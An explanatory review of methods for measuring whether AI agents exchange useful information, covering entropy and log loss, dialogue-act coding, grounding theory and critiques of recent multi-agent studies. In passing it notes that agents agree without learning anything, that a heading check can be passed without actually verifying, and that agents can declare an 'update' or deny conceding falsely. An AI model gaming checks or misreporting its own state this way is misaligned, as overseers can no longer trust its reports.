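# Measuring whether AI agents exchange information when they talk to each other

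## What it means for AI agents to exchange information

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that acts on text, called its context, and produces more text, which may be an answer, a command to some software, or a message to another agent. Developers now run groups of agents that divide up a programming job, negotiate, or check one another's answers. Each agent has its own context, so what one agent has read reaches another only through a message. Measuring information exchange between agents means finding out whether a message made its receiver better able to answer the question at hand.

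*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as multi-agent only when several models communicate, whether through messages, shared memory or an orchestration protocol. A single model that criticises its own draft is still one agent, however many steps it takes. A single agent has access to its whole history, while agents in a team must compress what they have seen into messages, which loses some of the information.

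Agent teams are an experimental feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and are off by default. Each agent has its own context window and a mailbox, which is a file that the other agents write to. The software reports a message as sent once the write succeeds, whether or not the recipient uses the contents. Most teams also have a shared task list, from which an agent can learn that a teammate has finished a job without receiving a message about it. Agents can also pass information through files in a shared folder. To attribute an effect to the messages, an analyst has to block these other channels or record them too. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) records them by representing each run of a coding team as a network of agents and files, with a timestamp on every message, write and read.

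### Activity and contribution

A message's informational contribution is the amount by which it reduces its receiver's uncertainty about the question at hand. Turns, words, messages per agent and expressions of agreement are easy to count, but these counts don't measure informational contribution.

Across the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, single agents averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning and response and succeeded 46.6% of the time. Hybrid teams, in which an orchestrating agent directs the others and they also talk to each other, averaged 44.3 turns and succeeded 45.2% of the time with a matched reasoning budget. On one benchmark, financial analysis, Kim and colleagues also estimated how much uncertainty about the key variables fell between the start and the end of coordination. It fell by an average of 1.4 bits in successful trials and 0.4 bits in failures (a bit is the uncertainty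 in one toss of a fair coin). This is a correlation, and perhaps both information and success simply came more readily in easier trials. On web browsing, the same estimate did not significantly predict whether a team would do better than a single agent.

Destefanis and Aste split the specification of a small program into four parts and distributed them among a team of agents. In teams of eight, the four agents that held no part sent 62% of the messages, averaging 13.7 each per run against 8.4 for the agents that did. They had to ask the others for everything. Their requests may well have drawn out useful facts, but ranking agents by message count would make them the main contributors to a specification they held no part of. In another task, eight agents each held one step of a calculation. They discussed in every run whether to round at each step or once at the end, but all ten runs failed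 because they never settled it.

Agreement is also an unreliable sign that agents have exchanged information. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable", which they tentatively attributed to the way developers train chat models. An agent with that habit will agree even with a message that gives it no information. Varied wording is weak evidence too. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that agents on a large forum wrote lively comments but exchanged little information. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) compared length with another measure in *CIG*, where people rated how far each contribution to a set of human debates and community meetings advanced the group's understanding. The number of updates a contribution made to a running list of claims tracked those ratings better than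 its length did.

### Five questions about a message

Five questions distinguish the ways a message can fail to help. Was the content new to the receiver? Was it relevant to the task? Did the receiver understand it? Did the receiver use it in its later words, forecasts or actions? Did the result improve?

Information can be new to an agent without being relevant to its task, or relevant without being new. An agent working on an outage may not know a disk's serial number, but learning it may not help, while a diagnosis it has already heard is relevant but no longer new. Linguists also consider the effort of processing a message when they judge its relevance. Chen and colleagues found that novelty and relevance accounted for most of what raters perceived as informational progress, and that the weakest aspect effectively capped the overall score. The raters were judging human speakers, so the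 pattern may not hold for agents, but it is still a reason to keep the answers to the five questions separate instead of averaging them.

An agent can receive a message without understanding it, so understanding must be checked separately. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, sent a language model a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed code and specified which entry to look up. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and all 25 when given eight times as much room to reason. In a longer conversation, agents also need common ground, meaning what they take to be mutually understood and accepted, before either can safely build on what it has told the other.

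Finding information in a message does not show that the receiver used it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) audits systems in which models pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. One test checks whether an analyst can decode information from the message, such as whether the sender had the right answer. The audit treats a positive result as evidence only about the message, and tests the receiver's behaviour separately.

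A message can be new, relevant, clear and influential and still do harm if it is false or if the receiver draws the wrong conclusion from it. A good result is weak evidence that agents exchanged information, since the team may have guessed or one agent may have had the answer all along. For this reason, *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) follows individual claims through a discussion to see which ones agents introduce, repeat, keep and lose. Chu and Shen trace bad results to their causes by asking whether the form of the message preserved the necessary information, whether the sender picked the right facts, and whether the recipient used them correctly.

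### A six-turn example

A constructed example helps to distinguish the five questions. A service has stopped, and two agents, A and B, must identify the cause. At the outset, the network, the disk and a backup job are equally likely causes. A has a log that rules out the network, and B has one that rules out the disk. Neither has seen the other's log. The actual cause is the backup job.

The conversation has six turns. (1) A says the network did not cause the problem. (2) B praises the point and urges care. (3) A repeats that the network did not cause the problem. (4) B says the disk passed its check. (5) A concludes that the backup job stopped the service. (6) B agrees.

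The agents took equal turns, stayed on the subject, and ended in agreement on the correct answer, all of which are usual surface signs of a good conversation. Identifying which turns helped them reach that answer requires three quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a question Y, given the probability p(y) that they attach to each possible answer y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

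The sum runs over all the answers. When the answers are equally likely, the formula reduces to the logarithm of their number, which is 1.58 bits for three causes, 1 bit for two, and 0 for one. A and B each begin at 1 bit because each has a log that rules out one cause. An outside reader who has seen neither log begins at 1.58 bits.

Conditional mutual information is the average fall in entropy that a message M brings to someone who already has the information K:

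I(Y; M | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, M)

The bar stands for "given". Mutual information is an average over all the ways the case could have turned out, whereas the example concerns one conversation with one outcome. For a single signal, Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* divides the probability of a state of affairs after the signal by its probability before, then takes the logarithm. Mutual information is the weighted average of these values.

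Log loss scores a forecast against what turned out to be true, written y*:

log loss = −log₂ p(y*)

A forecaster who gave the true cause a probability of one half has a log loss of 1 bit, and one who was certain of it has a log loss of zero. The drop in log loss after a message equals Scarantino's ratio for the true answer, so an experimenter can estimate the message's value by collecting the receiver's forecast before and after it. Chu and Shen explain that the lowest achievable average log loss with given information equals the remaining entropy. Conditional mutual information is therefore the average reduction in log loss that a message makes possible for an ideal forecaster.

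Entropy and log loss can move in opposite directions when a message is false. Suppose A had misread its log and told B that the backup job was not at fault, and B had then put 99% on the network and 1% on the backup job. B's entropy would have dropped from 1 bit to 0.08, which looks like a large contribution from A, but its log loss would have risen from 1 bit to 6.64. The philosopher Fred Dretske would not have called A's message information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) holds that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But agents do send each other false messages, so log loss should be reported alongside any drop in uncertainty when the true answer is available.

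With A and B both truthful, and both taking each other at their word, the six turns come out as follows.

| Turn | Message | Worth to the other agent | Worth to an outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: not the network | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| 2 | B: praise, and a call for care | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A: not the network, again | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B: the disk passed its check | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5 | A: it was the backup job | 0 | 0 |
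| 6 | B: agreement | 0 | 0 |

Turn 1 rules out one of the two causes still open to B, which doubles the probability B gives to the backup job and provides B with 1 bit of information. For the reader, it rules out one of three causes, which raises that probability from a third to a half and provides log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. B could have named the cause at turn 2 but gave a compliment instead. By turn 4, A and the reader each have two possible causes left, and B's report tells them both which one is correct.

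The zeros apply only to the question of what caused the outage. Warren Weaver, introducing Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, warned that information in this sense "must not be confused with meaning" (Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*). B's call for care has a meaning and might be sound advice, but it does not change how likely the network, the disk or the backup job is to be the cause.

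Turn 5 adds no facts, but it is the best evidence in the transcript of uptake, the receiver's use of a message in its later words, beliefs or actions. A's own log made the disk and the backup job equally likely explanations, so its firm conclusion suggests that it used the message in turn 4, although a guess would have been right half the time. B's agreement in turn 6 is weaker evidence. B had all the information it needed after turn 1, but nothing it says shows that it had combined A's report with its own log, and an agent that was only being polite would also have agreed.

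The zero for turn 5 also assumes that the receiver always combines facts correctly, which real models do not always do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a version of mutual information for observers with limited computing power. Under this definition, computation can "create usable information", for example by decrypting an intercepted message. If B had missed the inference, a message from A stating it would have improved B's forecast without containing any new fact.

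### Contribution depends on the receiver

Turn 1 has two different values in the table, and both are correct because the information a signal carries depends on what the receiver already knows. Dretske's definition of that information includes a term for the receiver's knowledge. In his chess example, a player who is told that a knight is not on one square learns where it is if the player already knows that every other square it could have moved to is occupied. Someone without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on that one square.

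The receiver who learns more from a message in one conversation can learn less on average. Suppose that A's log always shows whether the network was at fault, and B's log whether the disk was. In the third of outages caused by the disk, B already knows the cause, so A's report gives B no information. In the other two thirds it gives B 1 bit, for an average of 0.67 bits. The outside reader gets 1.58 bits in the third of outages where A names the network and 0.58 bits in the rest, for an average of 0.92. B therefore learned more than the reader from A's report in this outage, but would learn less over many outages. Anyone who scores a transcript without knowing what each agent had seen is in the reader's position, and may overestimate or underestimate how much the agents learned from each other.

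The form of a message also affects what the receiver can do with it, even when the sender is accurate and on topic. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered, with both types equally likely each time. If the agents exchange only their estimates of whether the order and delivery match, each has to report 50% whatever it has seen, so the best log loss stays at 1 bit. Exchanging the connector types reduces it to zero.

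Researchers run two kinds of debate between language models, which differ in who receives the information. In Du and colleagues' version of multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds to reach a common answer. Each copy receives messages from the others. Because they all see the same question, a message can contain reasoning or a recalled fact that another copy missed, but not a private log. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed oversight debate, in which two agents give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave "the most true, useful information". Only one agent can win, and both may be far more capable than the judge. The judge is the receiver here, so the relevant uncertainty is the judge's.

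## Labelling what each message does

The six-turn conversation was easy to score in bits because the logs and the true cause were available, but often an analyst has only the transcript. A common way to study a transcript is to label each utterance with its dialogue act, meaning what it does in the conversation, such as informing, asking, agreeing or correcting. DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2 Annotation Guidelines* (2015) explains that researchers built most labelling schemes for spoken conversation between two people, or among several who can see and hear each other. Agents' messages tend to be longer than spoken turns, and one message often does several things.

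### The coding procedure

Coders begin by splitting messages into units. Core and Allen's *Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme* starts a new unit wherever the set of functions changes. Saying "we'll get that couch" and then asking about an end table makes two units, while three clauses setting out one plan make a single unit.

The coders then choose a set of labels and write a manual with definitions, examples and rules for close calls. Two of them label the same sample without conferring, measure how often they agree, and revise the manual if they agree too rarely. Once they agree often enough, a language model can label the rest. The coders check its labels against their own on utterances they did not give it as examples.

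Even a reply as ordinary as "okay" can be hard to label, as Core and Allen's coders found. When one speaker proposes taking a train through Corning and the other says "okay", the second speaker may be accepting the plan or only showing that they heard it. The coder's choice between these readings changed the labels in three parts of the scheme. Core and Allen considered a rule that would count such a reply as acceptance unless the speaker later rejected or questioned the proposal. Coders face the same problem with agents that open every reply with "great point".

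### DAMSL and ISO 24617-2

DAMSL stands for Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers. Allen and Core (1997), in *Draft of DAMSL*, trace its structure to meetings of dialogue researchers in March 1996 and February 1997. They intended it as a shared top level that each project would refine for its own purposes.

Earlier schemes usually gave an utterance one label, and Core and Allen found this too restrictive. Under such a scheme, "it is raining" and an "okay" that accepts a proposal could both count as informing. An utterance can also do several jobs at once. If B replies to a question with "the disk passed its check, so I'll restart the service", B is answering, stating a fact and making a commitment. A coder with one label to give would have to discard two of those. DAMSL therefore has three layers, and an utterance can have labels in all of them:

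- Forward functions concern what the utterance sets up. They include asserting, reasserting, requesting information or action, offering and committing.
- Backward functions concern what it responds to. They include accepting or rejecting all or part of a proposal, showing that one has or hasn't understood, correcting a slip and answering.
- Utterance features record, among other things, whether the speaker is dealing with the task, managing the task or managing the communication itself.

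The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 24617-2, a standard for dialogue acts, in 2012. *Towards an ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation* (Bunt, Alexandersson and colleagues) had proposed nine independent dimensions, which include the task, feedback about understanding, turn-taking and social obligations. The standard's functions include inform, answer, agreement, correction, request and offer. According to DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2*, coders also record the sender, the addressees, the exact stretch of text that performs the act, and relations between acts. Recording the stretch of text and the relations is useful with agents, since a message to a group may answer one agent's question and inform the others. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) describes a revision that lets coders record the relations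 more accurately. The revised standard (ISO, 2020) also lets projects add labels for their own domain.

### Coding the six turns

In the outage example, A's log rules out the network and B's rules out the disk, which leaves the backup job as the remaining possible cause. Splitting B's second turn into praise and advice gives seven units in total. The table lists the main DAMSL labels for each unit and the unit's value to the agent receiving it.

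| Turn | Message | Main DAMSL labels | Worth to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: not the network | Assert | 1 bit |
| 2, first part | B: praise | Accept, acknowledge | 0 |
| 2, second part | B: call for care | Action-directive | 0 |
| 3 | A: not the network, again | Reassert | 0 |
| 4 | B: the disk passed its check | Assert | 1 bit |
| 5 | A: it was the backup job | Assert | 0 |
| 6 | B: agreement | Accept, acknowledge | 0 |

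The labels help separate the two useful reports from the praise, the advice and the repetition, but turn 5 has the same label as turns 1 and 4 although it adds no fact. A simpler scheme with a single "inform" label would group turns 1, 3, 4 and 5, though only two of them gave the receiver new information.

The labels would also stay the same if B had read A's log before the conversation. Turn 1 would still be an assertion, even though it would tell B nothing new, because coders label what a speaker is trying to do. DIT++'s *Annotation guidelines*, written for a related scheme, describe the task as identifying "the kind of intention that the speaker had". "Reassert" marks repetition that a coder can see in the transcript, but not facts that the receiver already had from elsewhere. The labels can also miss information that a question conveys. For example, an agent that asks why the disk failed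 also tells its partner that the disk failed.

Labels are better suited to describing how a conversation went. An analyst can use them to find unanswered questions, corrections that nobody took up, and assertions worth testing with forecasts made before and after each one. Acceptances and acknowledgements also matter as grounding acts, which add to, confirm or repair common ground.

### Agreement beyond chance

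Two coders who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of units on which the coders agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder used each label.

Suppose two coders label 200 units as either "inform" or "other", and each uses "inform" for 140 (70%) of them. Both choose "inform" for 125 units and "other" for 45, so they agree on 85% of the units. By chance, both would choose "inform" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of units and "other" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement (Pₑ) is 58%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. If both coders used "inform" for 90% of units, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

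Core and Allen adopted the rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.8 is reliable and one below 0.67 doesn't support even tentative conclusions. By that rule, the coders in the example would need to revise their manual, as Core and Allen needed to revise theirs. Their coders agreed 88% of the time on whether a speaker was committing to a future action, but the average kappa was only 0.15. Speakers rarely made such commitments, so chance agreement was already 87%.

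A model's labels need the same check. Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026), in *DELICHESS*, had people label 7,667 utterances from 107 group discussions of chess puzzles. A second set of human labels for 12 of the discussions agreed with the first on what each utterance did with a kappa of 0.715. Across all the discussions, kappa between Gemini 3.5 Flash and the original human labels was 0.514. Overall kappa can be acceptable even when a model misses nearly every instance of a rare category. Gemini found only 0.6% of the utterances that people had marked as potentially harmful to the discussion.

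### Five categories in agents' messages

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, applied this procedure to teams of three agents working for up to three rounds. They ran five kinds of team on 4,133 mathematics, general knowledge and code problems, once with a version of Qwen2.5 tuned to follow instructions and once with a version tuned for code. This produced 41,330 traces, each the full record of one team working on one problem.

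Two people read a sample of 400 traces and developed the categories from what they found. They settled on five:

- answer: the agent's final or closest answer;
- reasoning: steps towards it;
- verification: a check of the steps or the answer;
- reference: an explicit mention of another agent's reasoning or answer;
- unchanged: a statement that the answer stays as it was.

GPT-4o then labelled every sentence, with a kappa of 0.88 against human labels on held-out examples. Unlike DAMSL, the scheme allows only one label per sentence, so a sentence that both cites another agent and checks its work gets a label for only one of these.

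Most messages contained answers and reasoning. Verification appeared in 30–44% of debate messages, depending on the task and model, and references to other agents in 21–50%. Both were generally rarer in the other systems. Much of this follows from the prompts. The critic in the debate system is told to look for flaws. In the system with a planner, a solver and a reviewer, the planner is not allowed to give an answer, and about two thirds of messages on mathematics and general knowledge contained one. References to other agents also depended on the model. With the code-tuned model, about 30% of mathematics messages in the group revision systems referred to another agent, compared with 5–6% with the instruction-tuned model.

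### Masking one category at a time

To find out which categories mattered, Chun and Ahmed reran the teams and masked every sentence of one category before the other agents could read it. As a control, they masked randomly chosen text of the same length.

The table gives their results for mathematics with the instruction-tuned model. The first number in each cell is the share of messages in the original runs that contained the category, and the second is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they masked it.

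| System | Answer | Reasoning | Verification | Reference | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents in sequence | 99.9% / +17.7 | 98.6% / +18.1 | 0.3% / +13.8 | 6.9% / −12.3 | 0% / +0.7 |
| Planner, solver, reviewer | 69.8% / +10.6 | 97.4% / −18.6 | 16.6% / −6.8 | 14.6% / +18.0 | 2.7% / −4.3 |
| Debate with a judge | 99.5% / −0.1 | 98.5% / −1.8 | 36.7% / −18.1 | 40.2% / +5.6 | 3.4% / −33.0 |
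| Group revision, consensus | 98.8% / +7.7 | 92.0% / −1.3 | 1.0% / −3.2 | 5.8% / +2.6 | 0.03% / −2.8 |
| Group revision, vote | 98.7% / +6.2 | 92.8% / −1.7 | 0.8% / −4.2 | 5.3% / −38.7 | 0.05% / +35.0 |

There is only weak evidence for Chun and Ahmed's conclusion that teams generally do significantly worse without reasoning and verification. Masking reasoning lowered the planner–solver–reviewer team's score by 18.6 points, perhaps because it removed most of the plan, but raised the identical agents' score by almost as much. Averaged over the five systems, the effect of masking reasoning ranged from −1.7 to +2.0 points across the tasks and models. In debates about code, the effect of masking verification was +23.3 points with the code-tuned model and −8.7 with the other.

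Some of the largest effects can't be right as reported. The mathematics set had 869 problems, so three agents writing three times each would produce at most 7,821 messages. In the group that voted, 0.05% of messages, or about four, contained an "unchanged" statement. Masking four messages could change the results of at most four problems, or about half a percentage point, but the reported gain is 35 points.

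Other results also suggest a problem with the denominators. In three cases, the original accuracy plus the reported change comes to more than 100%, while the appendix gives the masked accuracy as exactly 100%. A fall of 29.7 points on code problems is not marked as statistically significant, although it would be far beyond chance on anything like the full set of 2,558. The masked accuracies may cover fewer problems than the originals. It is best to set aside the large effects for rare categories until someone recomputes the accuracies on matched problems.

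Small effects are also hard to interpret. Accuracy moved by up to 0.8 points even where a category never occurred and there was nothing to mask. The control, which masked random characters, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. But the same control was used for all five categories, whose average length ranged from 24 characters for answers to 917 for reasoning in the code-tuned model, so it could not match the amount of text masked in every category.

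A mask may also leave the information in place. In one of Chun and Ahmed's examples, an agent works out how much money someone has after an investment triples. The mask covers the line "Answer: $90", but the next agent can still read the calculation, which ends in 90. So even if accuracy doesn't drop after this kind of masking, the answer may still have been useful to the receiver.

### Requiring the missing categories

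Chun and Ahmed then tried to repair failures with a method called Category-Aware Recovery Augmentation (CARA). They instructed every agent to include reasoning and verification, and every agent after the first to refer to earlier messages. The software searches each message for the headings "Reasoning:", "Verification:" and "Reference:", and prompts the agent to revise up to three times if one is missing. An agent can therefore pass this test by including the heading "Verification:" without verifying anything.

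They applied CARA to two groups of problems. The first contained problems that a team had originally solved but failed under masking. CARA achieved its best recovery rate in this group, solving 154 of 179 mathematics problems (86%) for one team. But the unmodified team had already solved all 179, so removing the mask might have done as well.

The second group is a better test, because the teams had failed these problems both with and without masking. Average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%, depending on the task and model. Some of that would happen without CARA, because the agents sampled their replies with some randomness. A team with a 20% chance of solving a problem will fail it twice in a row 64% of the time, and still has a 20% chance of solving it on a third attempt. Rerunning the same problems without CARA, but allowing as much text, would show how much CARA adds. CARA used more tokens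 on average than the original systems in all three kinds of task, so the extra room to reason may account for part of the gain. Chun and Ahmed also selected only failures, so their test doesn't show how many correct answers CARA would spoil.

### Labels for deliberation

Chun and Ahmed's categories have no label for a question or for a newly reported fact. That is reasonable when all the agents see the same problem, but it would be a serious gap for A and B, who each have a private log. A project on teams like theirs would need a label for facts an agent reports from its own sources.

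DeliChess, Zhu and colleagues' chess dataset, has labels for how a group explores a decision. The nine labels in this set include proposing an answer, giving reasons, asking for reasons, exploring alternatives, criticising, agreeing and coordinating the final choice. Two other sets of labels record whether the speaker hedged and whether the same kind of message would be useful from an AI facilitator. The coders never saw the chess board, so a bad argument for a losing move still counts as giving reasons.

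The participants chose a move alone, discussed it in a group and then chose again, so Zhu and colleagues could compare the labels with improvement. Groups that gave more reasons improved more, with a correlation of 0.36. But longer discussions contain more messages of almost every type. When they used each label's share of the discussion instead, and adjusted for length and starting performance, no label reliably predicted improvement.

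In 162 cases, no group member started with the puzzle's best move. In 19 of these, the group ended up with a better move than any member had brought to the discussion. Those 19 discussions contained more reasoning and hedging, and less agreement. They were also longer, which the comparison did not adjust for, and 19 is a small sample.

### Agents that declare their own moves

Some systems make agents label each move as they make it, so the moves don't have to be labelled afterwards. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) defines 14 "typed epistemic acts", including propose, challenge, ground (tie a point to evidence), bridge (connect two positions) and update (revise one's own position). Four agents with different roles use these acts, and the software rejects any badly formed move and asks for another. The labels make it easy to separate objections from proposals and to keep a record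 of dissent.

Declared message types did not clearly improve decisions. A model acting as judge scored the full system 8.24 out of 10 on 45 tasks. It scored a version in which the agents followed the same stages but wrote free text 8.32, though on only 25 tasks, so the comparison is loose. A single agent scored 8.84 on the 45 tasks, and the full system used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent. A declared type is only the sender's description of its own message, so an agent can declare an "update" without having changed its view, and a format check won't reveal this.

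*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate platform, PERSUASIO, that allows six types of move: claim, why, since, question, concede and retract. Each type has a list of usual replies. For example, the usual replies to "why" are a reason, another claim or a retraction. People and models write ordinary sentences, and a model assigns the types. A debater who concedes the opponent's original claim or retracts their own loses, so the type of a move can decide who wins.

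The labelling was not very accurate. On a test of 60 utterances, three models had average F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 would mean finding every example of each type and mislabelling none. They often confused "why" with "question", and the score for GPT-4o, the best of the three, rose to about 0.77 without the "why" examples. In debates, each model judged whether it had conceded. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that tends not to concede could therefore win more often, whatever the quality of its arguments.

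## Checking whether agents reach shared understanding

A dialogue-act label such as "accept" records that an agent signalled understanding, but the agent may not have understood. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and gets the reply "Confirmed", when both have wrongly assumed that they share a time zone. Both messages would get sensible labels, even though the agents have different times in mind. Psychologists and linguists use the term "grounding" for the work that partners do to prevent such misunderstandings. Their research provides a scale for judging evidence of understanding, and two recent studies have applied ideas from this research to pairs of AI agents.

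### Contributions and the evidence for them

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, objected to models of conversation in which a statement joins the common ground as soon as someone makes it. If Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think of the wrong woman, or assume that she is leaving her husband when Ann meant her job. Ann and Bob would then have different beliefs about what they share, which could lead to more misunderstandings.

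Clark and Schaefer therefore divide a contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker either lets that evidence stand or corrects the partner. The content becomes common ground only when both phases are complete. There are five main kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

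- continued attention: the partner keeps listening and shows no sign of trouble;
- a relevant next contribution: the partner moves on to something that fits, such as an answer to a question;
- acknowledgement: the partner nods or says "uh huh";
- demonstration: the partner shows what they took the speaker to mean, for example with a paraphrase;
- display: the partner repeats all or part of the utterance word for word.

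For language models, this order should probably rank a paraphrase or a correct inference above a verbatim repeat, because a model can copy a sentence from its context without being able to use it. Repetition is still a good check on details that must be exact, such as a file path.

An acceptance is itself an utterance, so in principle it needs accepting too, and so on without end. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect weaker evidence of understanding at each step. In one of their recorded conversations, one speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thank you, which ends the exchange.

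How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain that partners aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes". Gossip requires little checking, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the number the operator gave them over 70% of the time. Under the principle of least collaborative effort (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), partners also try to minimise the total work they both do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A speaker may therefore offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because composing a perfect one can take more work overall. The easiest way to establish understanding also varies with the medium. An "okay" takes almost no effort on the telephone, but it can interrupt the other person in a typed chat.

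The computer scientist David Traum turned these ideas into grounding acts, which software can track one utterance at a time. They include presenting content, acknowledging it, repairing it and requesting a repair. Traum also suggested another way to stop the endless chain of acceptances, in which an utterance needs no acknowledgement if it only responds to an earlier one. In *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, Jokinen and Traum (2026) grade each piece of content by what has happened to it so far, such as whether a partner has left it unacknowledged, acknowledged it, repeated it back or asked for a repair. An analyst could keep the same record for every private fact in an agent conversation and see which ones nobody took up.

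### Grounding in the six turns

In the outage example, A presents its network report in turn 1. B's praise in turn 2 only acknowledges the report, and B could have given the same praise to any report, including one it had misread. A repeats itself in turn 3, which is reasonable given how little evidence it has that B understood. In turn 4, B moves on to the disk, which is at best a relevant next contribution. Clark and Schaefer rank that as weaker evidence of understanding than an acknowledgement.

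A's conclusion in turn 5 is the best evidence of uptake in the conversation and counts as a demonstration on this scale. B's agreement in turn 6 is another acknowledgement. The team reached the right answer, but only A gave good evidence of understanding.

B could have provided the missing evidence at turn 4 by writing that the disk had passed its check and that, since the network was also ruled out, the backup job must be the cause. That message would have shown that B understood turn 1 and given A the answer. Developers can instruct agents to state what follows from a partner's report instead of confirming that they received it. In the scheduling example, a reply that named a time zone would have exposed the mismatch.

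### Grounding acts as labels

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, created a set of grounding labels for conversations between people and chat models. The labels fall into three groups:

- Advancing acts signal that the partner has understood. They include acknowledging, asking a follow-up question, and simply taking the next relevant turn.
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. They include asking for clarification and "overresponding", which means giving more than the partner asked for.
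- Addressing acts respond to a failure. They include correcting the partner's misunderstanding, rewording one's own request, and restarting the conversation.

Three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each of three datasets. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.71 after they discussed their disagreements and labelled again, so coders working independently would probably agree less. GPT-4o-mini then labelled a larger sample. Its average F1 score against the human labels was 0.75.

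The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while the people talking to them did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues think this shows that the models fail to take the initiative. But in the dataset where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate may come partly from the assistant's role. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in how often they overresponded, which was in 45% of turns for the models and 5% for the humans.

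Trouble also tended to persist. In one of the datasets, 12% of users' first turns were addressing acts, but after one such turn, the user's next turn was also an addressing act 30% of the time. People did most of the repair in these chats, so in a team made up only of agents, an analyst should check whether any agent takes over that job. The models in these logs are now old, and the same rates may not apply to current agents talking to each other.

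### Comparing partners with strangers

When people repeatedly refer to the same objects, they develop short names for them, so "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to refer to something. Two agents that use the same words may have formed a pact, or they may be copies of one model that would have chosen those words anyway.

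A pseudo-pair, which is a conversation assembled from agents that never talked to each other, helps distinguish these explanations. Any similarity in the agents' wording must come from the task or from habits they already shared. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used pseudo-pairs to compare people with agents in a game about tangrams, abstract shapes with no obvious names.

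In each round, both players see the same board of 20 pieces, but only one of them, the informant, knows which piece is the target. The informant describes it and the other player guesses. A correct guess earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong guess costs two points and the round continues. The human data came from 42 pairs who had played 3,288 rounds by speaking. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play 905 rounds in text, and each agent could see the whole history of the game. The agents couldn't click, so the guesser chose a piece by giving the software its two-letter tag. The software ended the session if the informant broke the rule against mentioning the target's tag.

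To build the pseudo-pairs, the software matched rounds from two different real pairs under these rules:

- Both rounds had the same target, meaning the same outline for people and the same piece for agents.
- The rounds came at nearly the same point in their sessions, never more than two places apart.
- The rounds had a similar number of turns. The software relaxed this rule if it found no match.
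- Both rounds had succeeded or both had failed. The software relaxed this rule last, for 5% of agent matches and 0.5% of human ones.
- Each real pair could join only one pseudo-pair, and the longest sessions chose first.

Within these limits, the software took the closest available match for each round. However, it chose the partner session with the largest total score, which could favour looser matches. This produced 20 agent pseudo-pairs with 238 rounds and 21 human pseudo-pairs with 204 rounds.

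Wang and colleagues then looked for expressions that both partners had used and grouped near-equivalents such as "angular shape" and "angled form". For each speaker in each round, they calculated the share of turns that contained at least one shared expression. The table gives their comparison of real pairs with pseudo-pairs, along with measures of how each group played.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
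| Rounds solved | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Informant's words, first and second time a piece was the target | 29.0, then 15.3 | 71.7, then 69.1 |
| Turns per solved round, first 20 rounds and whole session | 3.9 and 2.6 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | about 1 in 5 | 97.9% |
| Turns with a shared expression, pseudo-pairs | rare | 98.2% |
| Odds ratio, real pairs against pseudo-pairs | 6.85 | 1.26 (not significant) |

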